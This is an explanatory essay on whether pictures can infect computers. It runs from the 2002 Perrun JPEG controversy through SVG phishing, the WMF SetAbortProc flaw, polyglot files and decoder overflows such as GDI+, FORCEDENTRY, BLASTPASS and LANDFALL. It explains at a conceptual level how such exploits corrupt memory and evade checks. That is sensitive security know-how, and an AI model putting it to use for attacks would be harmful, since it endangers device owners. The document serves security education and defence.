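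Graham Cluley compared Perrun to a cold that only affects "people who already have runny noses" in a Sophos press release, reproduced in Help Net Security's *Picture This*. He also complained that reports of infectious images on websites were scaremongering. Simon Perry of Computer Associates, another competitor, called the announcement a "scare tactic" in CBS News' *Alarming Times*.

These critics also had products to sell and may have benefited from a rival's embarrassment. Virus Bulletin (2002) remarked that the other companies were enjoying "the rare taste of the moral high ground", and that most of them found it hard to resist issuing their own press releases. It acknowledged that McAfee had stressed how minor the virus was, but questioned whether it was wise to give such a story to newspapers that were likely to quote it out of context. It also recalled that Gullotto had written to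 the magazine two years earlier to complain about another company's unnecessary warnings.

Gullotto defended the announcement on two grounds, the first being that customers had a right to know. In *Critics Say Antivirus Firms Pumping Up Fear!* (Technodrome, 2002), a news article copied to a security forum, he argues that somebody would have picked up the story anyway, and that McAfee's customers would then have asked why the company had not told them. This is a reasonable argument for publishing a technical description marked "low risk", but a weaker one for telling the public to reconsider sending photographs.

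The second was that he had been talking about the future. He conceded to IT World Canada that putting an executable into a JPEG "probably wouldn't work today, as things are", but maintained that software and file types might change so that image files could run programs. There was a precedent in Microsoft Word and Excel files, which could contain macros, small programs that run inside a document. Viruses had been using macros for years, so the Associated Press was wrong to report that data files had been safe until Perrun. But macro viruses became possible because Microsoft had built Word to run macros. Nobody had added a similar feature for JPEG, and Perrun did not make one any more likely.

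Gullotto's concern about hidden code has held up better. Lemos's report mentioned steganography as an obvious next step for virus writers. Criminals later hid malware in pixels, though they still needed a program to extract it.

Exaggerated warnings also do harm. Chris Wraight of Sophos argued that people who keep hearing about killer viruses that never arrive stop paying attention. He thought this might be why so many had not updated their software against Klez, a virus that really was filling inboxes in 2002. False alarms can also do direct damage. CBS News described a hoax that persuaded people to delete SULFNBK.EXE, a legitimate part of Windows, because they believed it was a virus.

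### The argument that pictures are inert

The critics' case against McAfee comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A decoder only computes pixel values from an image file, and ignores whatever it does not need for that.
2. The computer never runs pixel values, or the bytes that the decoder ignored, as code.
3. Therefore, opening a picture cannot infect a machine.

The argument refutes the claims made for Perrun. If a clean computer loads a website full of infected JPEGs, the browser computes the pixels and ignores the rest. Putting the whole virus inside the picture would not change this, because the executable had to run first to install the extractor, and nothing runs an executable stored in a JPEG.

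The second premise is false on an infected computer because the extractor runs the appended bytes, but it does so only because the victim has already run Perrun. Slashdot's *McAfee Manufactures Virus Threat*, an angry editorial published the day after the announcement, called this "a consequence of being infected, not a new method of being infected".

The first premise is less secure, because it describes a decoder that works as its programmers intended. One reader of the editorial repeated Duvos's point that if an attacker knows a viewer mishandles certain input, a specially made picture could take control of the viewer. Another replied that this could not happen with JPEGs, since the format is so complicated that everyone uses the same decoding library, libjpeg, which had no such fault. The first reader answered that nobody can assume this about any code, citing zlib, a widely used decompression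 library in which a serious fault had been found that March.

The reply about libjpeg was already out of date. Wilson describes a fault in the Netscape browser, which the Openwall security project had reported about two years before Perrun, according to *Inside the JPEG Virus* (Munro, 2004). Netscape used its own function, rather than the standard library, to read the comment segment of a JPEG, and a comment with a false length could make that function overwrite parts of the browser's memory with data from the file. Turning this into a working attack took considerable skill, but Openwall explained in its report how an attacker might get the browser to run code from the picture.

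Wilson related this to the Perrun virus, which had to install an extractor, EXTRK.EXE, to get its code out of the picture and into memory. The Netscape fault let code in an image reach memory without an extractor, so the victim did not have to run a suspicious program first. Wilson therefore called it naive to assume that an image file must be harmless because it is only data.

None of this vindicates McAfee's announcement. Perrun did not exploit a decoder fault, and the danger Gullotto described to IT World Canada was a change in what image files were designed to do. When Microsoft patched a JPEG fault in its software in September 2004, Rosenberger stressed that the cause was a programming error, not the JPEG format. The distinction matters because a company can fix a faulty decoder with an update, while a format that allowed pictures to run programs would put every user at risk even if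 the software worked perfectly.

Anyone who reads that a picture can infect a computer should therefore ask what other program must already be running, whether ordinary people have that program, and how they got it. Needing another program does not by itself disprove the claim, because every picture needs at least a viewer. Perrun needed an extractor that was found only on computers where someone had run the virus, so people could protect themselves by not opening unfamiliar executables. That precaution would not have protected Netscape users, because the flaw was in the browser itself.

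## Image formats that allow code and files that are two things at once

Some picture formats can contain code as well as image data. Windows began supporting one that could carry program code in about 1990, and today's browsers display another that can contain scripts. A file in either format can act without any fault in the decoder, because the software is working as designed. The critics who dismissed the Perrun virus in 2002 assumed that a picture file contains only data for a decoder to turn into pixels, which is true of JPEG but not of these two formats.

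### SVG files and their scripts

SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format. An SVG file describes shapes, such as a circle with a certain centre, radius and colour, and the browser draws them at whatever size the page needs. The text resembles HTML and can include links, animations, references to files on other servers, and scripts. A designer might use a script to make a chart respond to clicks.

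Whether the script runs depends on how the browser comes to open the file. W3C's *Conformance Criteria*, a chapter of the SVG 2 standard from the organisation that maintains many web standards, sets out the expected behaviour:

| How the browser opens the SVG | Scripts | Links | Files from other servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, as a page of its own | Run | Work | Load |
| As an embedded document inside another page | Run | Work | Load |
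| As an ordinary image or a page background | Do not run | Do not work | Do not load |

In an exchange that Glazkov (2013) quotes, Simon Pieters of the browser company Opera recalled that websites had long let strangers post images in comments because an image could not run a script. Browsers had to turn scripts off in SVG images to keep that assumption true. In 2014 a developer complained that browsers were implementing the SVG 1.1 standard incompletely, since the standard did not ban scripts in SVG images, and Lilley (2014) replied that the rule was in a separate specification. Browser developers now share an automated test for the rule, Chenney's *CSS Image Test*, which loads an SVG containing a script as an image and checks that the script does not run.

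Another participant in the 2013 exchange, Anne van Kesteren, pointed out a gap in the restriction. Suppose a forum lets members upload SVG files as profile pictures. The pictures are harmless on the forum's pages. But if an attacker sends a member a link to the file itself and the member opens it, the browser treats the file as a page belonging to the forum, and a script inside it can use the member's login to read or post messages.

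### SVG attachments in phishing emails

Scripts can also run from SVG files sent as email attachments. Xavier Mertens of the SANS Internet Storm Center explains that Windows opens SVG files in the browser by default, so the script runs when the recipient opens the attachment. The script Mertens examined sent the browser to a phishing site. Its author had labelled it "ECMAScript", the formal name of the JavaScript standard, probably to get past filters that search for "JavaScript".

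Over three days in February 2026, Microsoft saw a phishing campaign send more than 1.2 million messages with SVG attachments to users at over 53,000 organisations. Opening an attachment launched the browser, which fetched a fake security check and then a fake sign-in page. *Fake Voicemail SVG Attachments Fuel Large-Scale Phishing Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a smaller wave that August, with over 26,000 messages to 5,527 organisations.

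A script in an SVG can do roughly what a script on a web page can do. It can't install a program by itself. It can show a convincing sign-in form, but the form steals a password only if the victim types it in.

SVG has become less common in these attacks. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), its share of malicious email payloads fell from 23% in July 2025 to around 7% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft links the fall to the decline of Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that it disrupted in March and whose customers favoured SVG. The method still works, and among phishing emails that led to a fake security check, SVG's share rose from 5% in April to 26% in June. The total number of these emails fell sharply over the same period, so the number using SVG rose only from about 410,000 to 570,000.

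In autumn 2025 Microsoft stopped two versions of Outlook from displaying SVG images inside messages. The change affected fewer than 0.1% of images sent through Outlook, according to SC Media's *Attacks prompt inline SVG image blocking in Microsoft Outlook*. As Constantinescu (2025) notes in *Microsoft Outlook Blocks Inline SVG Images to Curb Security Threats*, users can still open SVG attachments, so the change did little about campaigns like the one in February.

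### The Windows Metafile flaw

A Windows Metafile, or WMF, is a list of drawing commands. According to *Inside the Windows Meta File format* (Ferrie, 2006), the file has a short header followed by records, each holding a length, the number of a Windows graphics function and that function's data. To display the picture, Windows calls each record's function in turn, for example to draw a line or fill a rectangle. Russinovich (2006), in *Inside the WMF Backdoor*, calls such a file a script, whereas a GIF or JPEG stores a finished image. The commands adapt to any screen or printer resolution, which made the format popular for clip art.

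One of the commands, SetAbortProc, helped users cancel print jobs. Early versions of Windows could not take the processor away from a busy program, so to let the user stop a long print job, Windows had to keep calling a piece of the printing program's own code, the abort procedure, to check whether to continue. SetAbortProc told Windows which code to call. According to Microsoft's account in *Looking at the WMF issue, how did it get there?* (Toulouse, 2006), its developers added metafiles to Windows 3.0 around 1990 and let these files use the existing graphics commands, including SetAbortProc, and Windows trusted the records completely.

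A metafile stored the abort procedure in the record, so anyone who made a metafile could include machine code that Windows would run while drawing the picture.

By 28 December 2005, attackers were exploiting this flaw, now known as CVE-2005-4560, on fully patched Windows XP machines, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Windows Metafile handler SETABORTPROC GDI Escape vulnerability* (2005). Visiting a web page could be enough to run the code, although Internet Explorer refused to process this type of record. Toulouse explains that attackers put the metafile in a frame within the page. The browser passed the frame's content to Windows, which opened it in the Picture and Fax Viewer, and the viewer ran the code while converting the picture for printing. Google Desktop Search, which indexed the files on a computer, could trigger the code without anyone opening the picture, once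 a malicious metafile reached a folder it indexed.

Estimates of who was at risk differed because some counted every computer with the flawed code and others counted only those where attackers could easily reach it. *It's not a bug, it's a feature* (Mikko, 2006), a post on F-Secure's blog, suggested that the flaw affected more computers than any other in history, since every version of Windows from 3.0 onwards seemed to have it. Ferrie agreed that the old versions contained the same code, but they had no default program for opening metafiles, so attackers could not reach the code in the same way unless the user had installed one. According to Toulouse, Windows 98 and Me also ignored the SetAbortProc command unless they were printing. Microsoft's January 2006 update removed support for the command in metafiles.

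### Whether the flaw was a bug or a feature

Most attacks in the news at the time used buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into a neighbouring part of memory. Seltzer (2005) pointed out in *Another WMF (Windows Major Foul-Up)* that the metafile attack did not. In *WMF round-up, updates and de-mystification*, a message to a security mailing list, Ferrie (2006) objected to the word "bug" because the command had legitimate purposes, though he thought the design poor. In a later message, he called it "insecure-by-design, but it's working exactly as written".

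The best evidence for this view comes from Wine, software that lets other operating systems run Windows programs. Wine's developers wrote their own version of the Windows functions, and it had the same flaw. According to Ferrie, they had followed the documentation, which described the function exactly as it behaved.

Steve Gibson, a security commentator, suggested that Microsoft had planted a backdoor. His test file ran its code only when the record had an impossible length, which looked like a secret key. Russinovich traced this to the test file, which had only one record. Windows called the abort procedure after every record except the last, when there was nothing left to cancel. The false length made Windows misread its position in the file and continue as though another record followed. If the file had contained a real second record, a correct length would have worked too.

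Microsoft's defence also had a weakness. Toulouse acknowledged that Internet Explorer refused these records because people had recognised the danger. *Microsoft knew about the WMF flaw for years* (Evron, 2006) quotes Richard M. Smith, who took this as confirmation that Microsoft had long known about the flaw. It at least suggests that someone had seen the risk and protected one program while leaving the command available to others, which would be negligence rather than a plot.

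The mechanism is more accurately called a feature, since the code worked as intended. The mistake was keeping it after people had started opening pictures from strangers. Microsoft had to remove the command rather than correct a calculation. The same metafile reader also had ordinary programming errors, including 15 possible buffer overflows by Ferrie's count, but those fall under memory corruption.

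### How one file can be valid in two formats

A *polyglot file* is valid in two formats at once, so one program may display it as a picture while another runs code from it. Such files are possible because formats differ in where they keep their identifying bytes and in which other bytes programs ignore. A GIF begins with the letters "GIF", and a typical viewer stops reading at the byte that marks the end of the picture. A ZIP archive has its table of contents at the end, and many programs that open archives accept other data at the front. A file that starts as a GIF and ends as a ZIP archive can therefore open in both kinds of program.

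Some formats can't be combined in one file. GIF and PNG, for example, must start with different bytes. HTML is much easier to combine with other formats because browsers tolerate badly formed pages. The JPEG with the Ramnit script relied on similar tolerance.

In 2008, Billy Rios, Nathan McFeters and other security researchers publicised GIFAR, which combined a GIF with a Java archive, or JAR. A JAR is a ZIP file that holds a Java program. The Java plug-in, which many browsers then used to run small programs called applets, could read the combined file as a JAR. An attacker would upload the file to a website that accepted pictures, and the site would check it and find a valid GIF. The attacker would then set up a page elsewhere that made visitors' browsers load the same file as an applet.

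Java let an applet communicate with the site it came from, which here was the site hosting the picture. If the visitor was logged in there, the applet could send requests in the visitor's name. Viewing the GIF as a picture did not run the applet. Sun Microsystems, the company behind Java, blocked this attack with an update in December 2008, and the major browsers later dropped the Java plug-in.

In 2015, the security researcher Saumil Shah presented Stegosploit, which combined steganography with a file that was valid as both an image and web code. Shah hid the code for a browser attack in the picture's pixels. The browser loaded the file as an image and also ran it as code, which contained a small extractor. The extractor read the pixel values through the canvas, a standard browser feature for drawing, then reassembled the hidden code and ran it.

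A browser that loaded a Stegosploit file only as an image drew the picture and ran nothing, although some news reports took the method to mean that looking at a picture could infect a computer. To run the hidden script, the attacker needed a page or server that presented the file as code. Even then, the script had no more power than any other script on a web page unless the browser had a fault to exploit. Shah demonstrated the method with a fault in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had already patched. Browsers now also refuse to run a file as a script if the server labels it as an image. Attackers can label files on their own servers however they like, but there they could just as well serve an ordinary malicious page.

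### Files with misleading names

People and programs can mistake a file's format even when the file isn't a polyglot. A program may identify the format by the file extension, the type a server declares or the first few bytes, and these can disagree. Security specialists call this content-type confusion.

The metafile attacks exploited the fact that a file's name need not match its format. The CERT Coordination Center warned that attackers could give a metafile a name ending in .jpg or .gif. The Picture and Fax Viewer would still open it, and Windows recognised the metafile from its opening bytes, so a company that blocked only names ending in .wmf was still exposed. Opening the supposed JPEG could infect the machine, but this was not evidence that the JPEG format was unsafe, because the file contained no JPEG data.

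Misleading file names also fool people. Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025) describes an attachment named "23mb – PDF- 6 pages.svg". A hurried reader takes it for a PDF, but Windows opens it in the browser because the name ends in ".svg".

### The Steam wallpapers

In June 2026, the security company Kaspersky (2026) reported malware in desktop wallpapers on Steam Workshop, where users of the gaming platform Steam share things they have made. It found dozens of infected packages, many with thousands or tens of thousands of downloads. The attackers mainly wanted to steal gaming accounts.

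The wallpapers were for Wallpaper Engine, an application that puts moving backgrounds on the desktop and accepts videos, interactive scenes, web pages and applications. The malicious items were all application wallpapers, which Starodubov and Brylev describe in *Gamers beware* as "essentially standalone programs". The packages contained Windows executables, program libraries or scripts, sometimes in a password-protected archive. In most variants the malware started as soon as the user applied the wallpaper. A sample from December 2025 was a desktop game that worked normally while it installed the remote-control program DarkKomet and a library that took over the user's Steam sessions.

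These were programs, not infected pictures, though their distributors presented them as wallpaper. Anyone who downloaded one was installing a stranger's software, which Wallpaper Engine ran because running programs was one of its advertised features. The case is no reason to fear a photograph used as a desktop background. Valve, which owns Steam, removed the infected items, but TechRadar warned that attackers could easily upload new ones.

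### Telling an active format from a passive one

An image format is best called active if a file can make a correctly working program do something besides display the picture. Commands alone don't make a format active, since a metafile record that draws a line can affect only the picture. By that rule, JPEG, GIF and PNG are passive. WMF was active because of SetAbortProc, even though nearly all its other commands just drew things. SVG is active when a browser opens it directly, but passive when a page loads it as an ordinary image. Even an SVG without a script can be active in a small way, because it can fetch a file from another server, which reveals that somebody has opened the SVG.

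The rule applies to the format that the program recognises, whatever the file is called, and a polyglot needs a separate answer for each of its formats. The rule is reliable only if the program works correctly, so it may fail when a decoder has a bug.

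## Pictures that exploit faults in image decoders

Before a decoder unpacks a picture, it uses numbers in the file to calculate how much memory to reserve. If one of those numbers is false and the decoder doesn't check it, the decoder may write more data than the reserved space can hold. The extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, a common form of *memory corruption*, which is any fault that lets input overwrite parts of memory it should not reach.

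The harm depends on what the extra bytes overwrite. A running program keeps pixel values close to its own records, some of which are pointers, numbers that give the position of something else in memory. Some pointers give the position of the code the program should run next. If a malformed picture replaces one of these with a number the attacker chose, then when the program later uses the pointer, the processor goes to the attacker's position and runs what is there. That may be bytes from the picture or a piece of the program's own code that the attacker wants to misuse. Many malformed pictures only crash the program, because they overwrite something at random.

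The false number may look harmless. Programs store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and 32 bits can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. A result above that range wraps round and starts again from zero. Wilson describes a fault of this kind in Window Maker, a desktop program for Linux, which multiplied a picture's width by its height without checking for overflow. If a file gives the picture's size as 65,537 by 65,536 pixels, the true product is about 4.3 billion, but the 32-bit result is 65,536. A program that allows one byte per pixel would reserve 64 kilobytes of memory and then start writing four gigabytes of data.

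### The Windows JPEG flaw of 2004

On 14 September 2004, Microsoft released an update, MS04-028, for a fault in GDI+, a Windows component that many programs used to display pictures. Nick DeBaggis, who discovered the fault, described it in *Microsoft GDIPlus.DLL JPEG Parsing Engine Buffer Overflow* (Nick D., 2004) and traced it to the JPEG comment segment. A JPEG comment starts with its length, which includes the two bytes that hold the length itself, so the smallest correct value is 2. GDI+ subtracted 2 from the length before checking it. If the file gave a length of 0, the result was −2, which in 32 bits wraps round to 4,294,967,294. GDI+ then tried to copy about four gigabytes into memory.

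The copy overwrote records that Windows keeps of which blocks of memory are free. These records contain pointers, which Windows follows and updates when a program frees a block. If an attacker has replaced the pointers, the update writes a value the attacker chose to a location the attacker also chose. The security company eEye, which analysed the fault with DeBaggis, found that a picture could cause such a write.

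Netscape's earlier fault with JPEG comments came from almost the same mistake. *JPEG COM Marker Processing Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2000) reports that a length of 1 triggered the fault, and that a few lines of code fixed it by rejecting any length below 2. Solar Designer published the fault partly to prove that software which reads files from strangers is "security-critical", the term used in the announcement, *OW-002-netscape-jpeg* (2000). A later revision of the article notes that Microsoft introduced the fault in its products a couple of years after Netscape had fixed it, and took another two years to remove it.

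Microsoft (2004) correctly stressed that an attacker could not force anyone to open a malicious file, but a victim could open one by visiting a web page, previewing an email, reading an Office document that contained the picture, or viewing the folder where it was stored. People do these things routinely without treating them as risks. The attacker's code then had the same rights as the user, so anyone logged in as an administrator could lose control of the whole computer.

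Whether the JPEG could take over a computer depended on which copy of the decoder processed it. Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 came with the faulty version, although Windows XP Service Pack 2 already included a corrected one. Windows 98 and Windows 2000 did not include the faulty version, but other Microsoft programs could install it. Office XP and some related products used their own copy even on Windows XP, so updating Windows did not protect someone who opened the picture in Office.

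Munro reported that demonstration code was on the web within days of the update. Betteridge's eWeek article *Windows JPEG Exploit Ventures into the Wild* (2004) reported that, two weeks after the update, the Usenet provider EasyNews had found two pictures that exploited the flaw to install Radmin, a program for controlling a computer remotely, but did not copy themselves. Securelist's *Never say never* describes a mass mailing of a 4,098-byte JPEG that was meant to download a backdoor but failed, probably because its author had not tested it.

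### What the flaw changed in the argument about JPEG viruses

Five months before the update, Wilson had concluded that image files were no more dangerous than any other file a user might click on, because every known threat relied on some other weakness. The GDI+ flaw was another such weakness, but it came with Windows XP, so an attacker did not need anything like Perrun's extractor.

Securelist slightly overstated the case when it wrote that the flaw had disproved the "misconception that JPEGS can't carry viruses". The pictures that EasyNews found could infect a computer, but they could not reproduce, so the JPEG virus of the 1994 joke still did not exist. The distinction would matter little to a victim, however, and code that has taken over a computer could in principle send out more infected pictures.

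The sceptics' reassurances could also go out of date. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of Good Times, a hoax which warned that merely reading a certain email would damage the computer. Experts laughed, because plain text could not do that. A few years later, email programs supported web pages and active content, and opening a message from a stranger had become a real risk. A statement such as "opening a JPEG cannot infect a computer" is true only of particular software. It was false for an ordinary Windows XP machine in September 2004, and the update made it true again only with respect to this flaw.

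### FORCEDENTRY

In 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's iPhone and found a *zero-click* attack, which works without the victim opening or tapping anything. It arrived through Apple's messaging service, iMessage, so the attacker needed only a phone number or Apple ID. Citizen Lab (2021) called the attack FORCEDENTRY and attributed it to NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware. NSO had probably been using it since at least February, and Apple released a fix on 13 September.

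Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, analyzed a sample of the exploit. They considered it one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen (Beer and Groß, 2021).

The file's name ended in .gif. Apple wanted GIF animations to loop, so the phone copied any attachment with that ending before showing the message. The copying software ignored the name and worked out the format from the contents, as Windows had done with metafiles disguised as JPEGs. As a result, anyone who could send a message could reach more than 20 image decoders, some of them for obscure formats. NSO's "GIF" was really a PDF containing a picture in the JBIG2 format.

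JBIG2 is a black-and-white image format from the late 1990s, when office scanners needed to produce very small files. On a page of text the letter *e* may occur hundreds of times, so a JBIG2 file can store one *e* and a list of the places where the decoder should draw it. Because scanned letters are never quite identical, the file can also include corrections, which the decoder applies by combining two groups of pixels with a logical operation. With XOR, for example, the decoder flips only the pixels where the correction has a 1. JBIG2 also offers AND, OR and XNOR. A JBIG2 file is in effect a list of drawing commands that the decoder carries out in order.

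The fault was another integer overflow. To draw text, Apple's decoder counted the letter shapes it would need and stored the total in 32 bits. NSO's file made the total too large to fit, so it wrapped round to a small number. The decoder then reserved too little memory for its list of shapes and wrote past the end.

The decoder would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed if nothing had stopped it. The attackers avoided this by arranging the memory so that the first extra entries overwrote part of the decoder's list of the file's parts. The decoder then no longer recognised the remaining groups of shapes as shapes, so it stopped copying them. A few entries also overwrote part of the record that describes the page, changing the page's height to a huge number. The decoder uses the height to check that a drawing command stays on the page, so the false height let commands read and change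 memory far outside the picture.

### A computer made of drawing commands

At this point NSO could alter the decoder's memory but did not know where the parts worth altering were. Modern systems place a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts, a defence called *address randomisation*, so a fixed list of changes would probably alter the wrong places. Attackers who exploit a browser can usually get round this with a script that inspects memory and calculates the right addresses. JBIG2 has no scripts, so NSO's developers built a substitute out of the logical operations.

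Two of those operations are enough to add a pair of bits:

| *a* | *b* | *a* XOR *b* (last digit) | *a* AND *b* (carry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, 1 + 1 gives 10, which is binary for two. For longer numbers, each position also has to take in a carry *c* from the position to its right:

sum = *a* XOR *b* XOR *c*

new carry = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND (*a* XOR *b*))

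Adding 3 (011) and 1 (001) starts at the right, where 1 + 1 gives 0 and a carry. In the middle position, 1 + 0 plus the carry again gives 0 and a carry. The left position has only the carry, which gives 1, so the result is 100, or four. A circuit that repeats these formulas for 64 positions can add 64-bit numbers, using 320 operations in this textbook design.

Drawing commands can do more than addition. Beer and Groß point out that an AND followed by an XOR with 1 makes a NAND gate, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone. NSO's file contained more than 70,000 drawing commands that together formed a small computer, with registers to hold intermediate numbers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. The exploit used this computer to search the phone's memory and calculate the addresses it needed, while the decoder processed the commands as if it were unpacking a scanned page.

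FORCEDENTRY comes closer than any other case to a picture that computes. Its drawing commands did the calculating, and during this stage the processor ran only Apple's own code. The Windows metafiles, by contrast, contained ordinary machine code, which Windows ran because the format allowed it, and Stegosploit needed a browser to run the file as a script. Critics of the Perrun warning had argued that a computer never runs the contents of a picture as code. That was still literally true of FORCEDENTRY at this stage, but it did not protect the phone.

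The attack still depended on the fault. A decoder that works correctly carries out the same logical operations, but only on the page, so they can produce only a black-and-white image. The circuit was dangerous because the false page height let it work on the rest of the decoder's memory.

Beer and Groß (2022) explain in their second article that the circuit served only to start the next stage, a set of expressions stored in the same file. Apple's software has a small language for filtering lists, for instance to pick out the names that start with T, and expressions in that language could call almost any function on the phone. The first expressions deleted the fake GIF to remove the evidence. Others exploited design flaws to get similar expressions evaluated in CommCenter, a process outside the restricted environment where the picture had been decoded. That process sent the phone's model and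 software version to a server, then downloaded and ran a further stage. Beer and Groß could not follow the attack beyond this point, but the download presumably led to Pegasus, so the picture did not need to contain the spyware itself.

Apple later cut down what such expressions can do. It also reduced the number of image formats that this part of iMessage would decode.

### Weird machines

Computer scientists call the kind of computer that NSO built a *weird machine*, which Bratus and colleagues define as a part of the attacked program that an attacker can program through crafted input. Its instructions are operations the program already performs. In the GDI+ attack, the bookkeeping for free memory works as an instruction to write a certain value in a certain place. In FORCEDENTRY, the instructions are JBIG2's corrections to scanned letters. Bratus and colleagues regard a working exploit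 as a proof that the target can perform a computation people had thought impossible for it.

Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, makes the idea exact. A programmer has an intended machine in mind, with certain states and permitted steps between them. The real computer has far more states than that, and Dullien divides them into three groups that do not overlap:

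*Q* = *Q*sane ∪ *Q*trans ∪ *Q*weird

A program's sane states correspond to states of the intended machine. Transitory states occur briefly on the way from one sane state to another. All other states are weird states, which the programmer never planned for. If a fault puts the program into a weird state, it may keep processing input with the same code, which now transforms states it was not written for. The resulting computing device is called a weird machine. An attacker exploits the program by preparing it, moving it into a weird state, and then sending input that makes it break one of its security rules.

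FORCEDENTRY worked this way. The attackers arranged memory, used an overflow to give the page an impossible height, and then used the remaining drawing commands as a program.

Dullien also observes that what counts as program and what counts as data depends on the point of view. The programmer sees the decoder as a program that processes the picture, while the attacker sees the picture as a program that operates on the decoder's memory. Mathematically, neither view is more correct. This weakens the old reassurance that a picture is "only data", though the attacker's view is of little use in normal operation, because the programmer intended every state the input can reach.

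Security researchers have often judged a weird machine by whether it is Turing-complete, meaning that it could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Whether FORCEDENTRY meets that standard is debatable. Beer and Groß call its circuit computationally equivalent to JavaScript, but a fixed sequence of gates that runs once is strictly weaker than a computer that can repeat steps without limit. Dullien considers Turing-completeness the wrong test, because an attacker needs only enough computing power to break a security rule, and that may be very little.

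Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets and gives each one to whoever sends the right password. Dullien writes the server in two ways and lets the attacker flip any one bit in its main memory at any moment. The first version keeps the passwords and secrets in a linked list, where each entry contains a pointer to the next. Flipping a bit in a pointer can make the server misread where an entry begins. The server then overwrites somebody else's password with a number the attacker can predict, and the attacker sends that number to collect the secret. The second version keeps the passwords and secrets in a row of slots and searches them from start to finish. Dullien proves that flipping a bit in this version gives the attacker no significant advantage over guessing passwords.

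Both servers do the same job when nothing goes wrong and differ only in how they arrange their data. The proof covers a toy program, and it would be hard to write one for an image library with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Dullien notes that even experts routinely dismiss faults as harmless and are wrong.

### Attacks since 2023

Pictures have continued to carry attacks on phones. The table compares the best-documented recent cases with the two above.

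| Attack or flaw | Picture format | What the victim had to do | Reported targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI+ (MS04-028), 2004 | JPEG | View the picture, or a page, email or folder containing it | Usenet users and recipients of mass mailings |
| FORCEDENTRY (CVE-2021-30860) | JBIG2 inside a PDF named as a GIF | Nothing | A Saudi activist |
| BLASTPASS (CVE-2023-4863) | WebP | Nothing | An employee of a civil society organisation based in Washington |
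| Apple ImageIO (CVE-2025-43300) | DNG, a format for unprocessed camera images | Apparently nothing, in attacks through WhatsApp | Specific individuals, whom Apple did not name |
| LANDFALL (CVE-2025-21042) | DNG | Unknown, possibly nothing | Samsung Galaxy owners, mainly in the Middle East |

BLASTPASS was another NSO attack through iMessage. It exploited libwebp, a Google library that decodes WebP pictures on Apple's devices and in most web browsers. According to Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025), the flaw let a picture write one 32-bit number 88 bytes beyond the end of a table, after which the decoder detected an error and stopped. That one misplaced number was enough to start the attack, without using WebP's features to do any computing. Project Zero had initially suspected that NSO had built another computer out of those features, a hunch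 it later called "completely wrong".

FORCEDENTRY is therefore an extreme case and a poor guide to how decoder attacks usually work. An attacker who can reach ordinary code or scripts by a shorter route has no reason to build an adder from corrections to scanned letters, as FORCEDENTRY did, even though every exploit programs a weird machine in Dullien's broad sense.

In August 2025 Apple fixed a flaw in ImageIO, the same library that had opened NSO's fake GIF, and warned that someone might already have used it in a highly sophisticated attack on specific people. WhatsApp then disclosed a flaw that attackers may have combined with Apple's to make a victim's device fetch the malicious picture. While looking for samples of the iPhone attack, researchers in Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a different attack on Android.

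The Android spyware LANDFALL targeted the Galaxy S22, S23 and S24. Once installed, it could record through the microphone and collect photographs, contacts, messages and the phone's location. The Hacker News' *Zero-Day to Deploy LANDFALL Android Spyware* (2025) dates the samples from July 2024 to February 2025. Samsung fixed the flaw in April 2025, so even fully updated phones were vulnerable for at least nine months. Nobody has established who the attackers were.

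Reports differ on whether LANDFALL needed a click. TechSpot calls it one of the most intricate zero-click exploits on Android in recent years. Unit 42 wrote only that the pictures were "possibly" delivered that way, and The Hacker News adds that there is no sign of a WhatsApp flaw that would have made zero-click delivery possible. The cautious version is better supported, because investigators can tell from a recovered picture which decoder fault it exploits, but not how the victim came to open it.

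LANDFALL's pictures also resembled polyglot files. The attackers had embedded ZIP archives in them, so the pictures carried the spyware as well as the exploit. A decoder without the fault would not normally have unpacked the archive. On a vulnerable phone, the exploit extracted the spyware, a task Perrun had left to a separate extractor, so the attackers did not have to install anything beforehand.

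### What a decoder attack depends on

A picture of this kind works only against decoders with a particular fault. Other software usually shows an error message, crashes or just displays an image. LANDFALL targeted three generations of one manufacturer's phones. FORCEDENTRY's request for its next stage included the exact phone model and software build, presumably so that the server could send something suited to that phone. Installing updates therefore protects people well against known flaws, but it could not have helped the first victims of FORCEDENTRY or LANDFALL, because no update existed yet.

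Even when an image reaches the right decoder, attackers now find it harder to take control. Modern systems randomise memory addresses, which Windows XP did not do in 2004. Newer iPhones also use pointer authentication, in which the processor attaches a cryptographic check to certain pointers and refuses any that have been changed. FORCEDENTRY got past this partly by overwriting its targets with genuine objects of a related type, whose checks were valid, and partly by forging a field that iOS did not protect before version 14.5. The later escape into CommCenter corrupted no memory, so defences against memory corruption had no effect on it.

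That escape was necessary because a decoder on a modern phone often runs in a process with few rights. An attacker who takes over the decoder may gain little beyond the ability to attack something else, and each further step may need another flaw. The code in the 2004 pictures could install a remote-control program straight away because it ran with the user's own rights. Long chains of flaws are expensive to find and become much less useful once someone else discovers them. This probably explains why the known zero-click victims are people such as activists, whom a government or another well-funded customer wanted to watch, while the GDI+ pictures were posted on Usenet for anyone to open.

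None of these attacks needed steganography. The false comment length in a GDI+ picture is visible at the start of the comment, and DeBaggis told administrators which four bytes to search for. The 70,000 JBIG2 commands are also visible in the file, although their purpose is hard to recognise.

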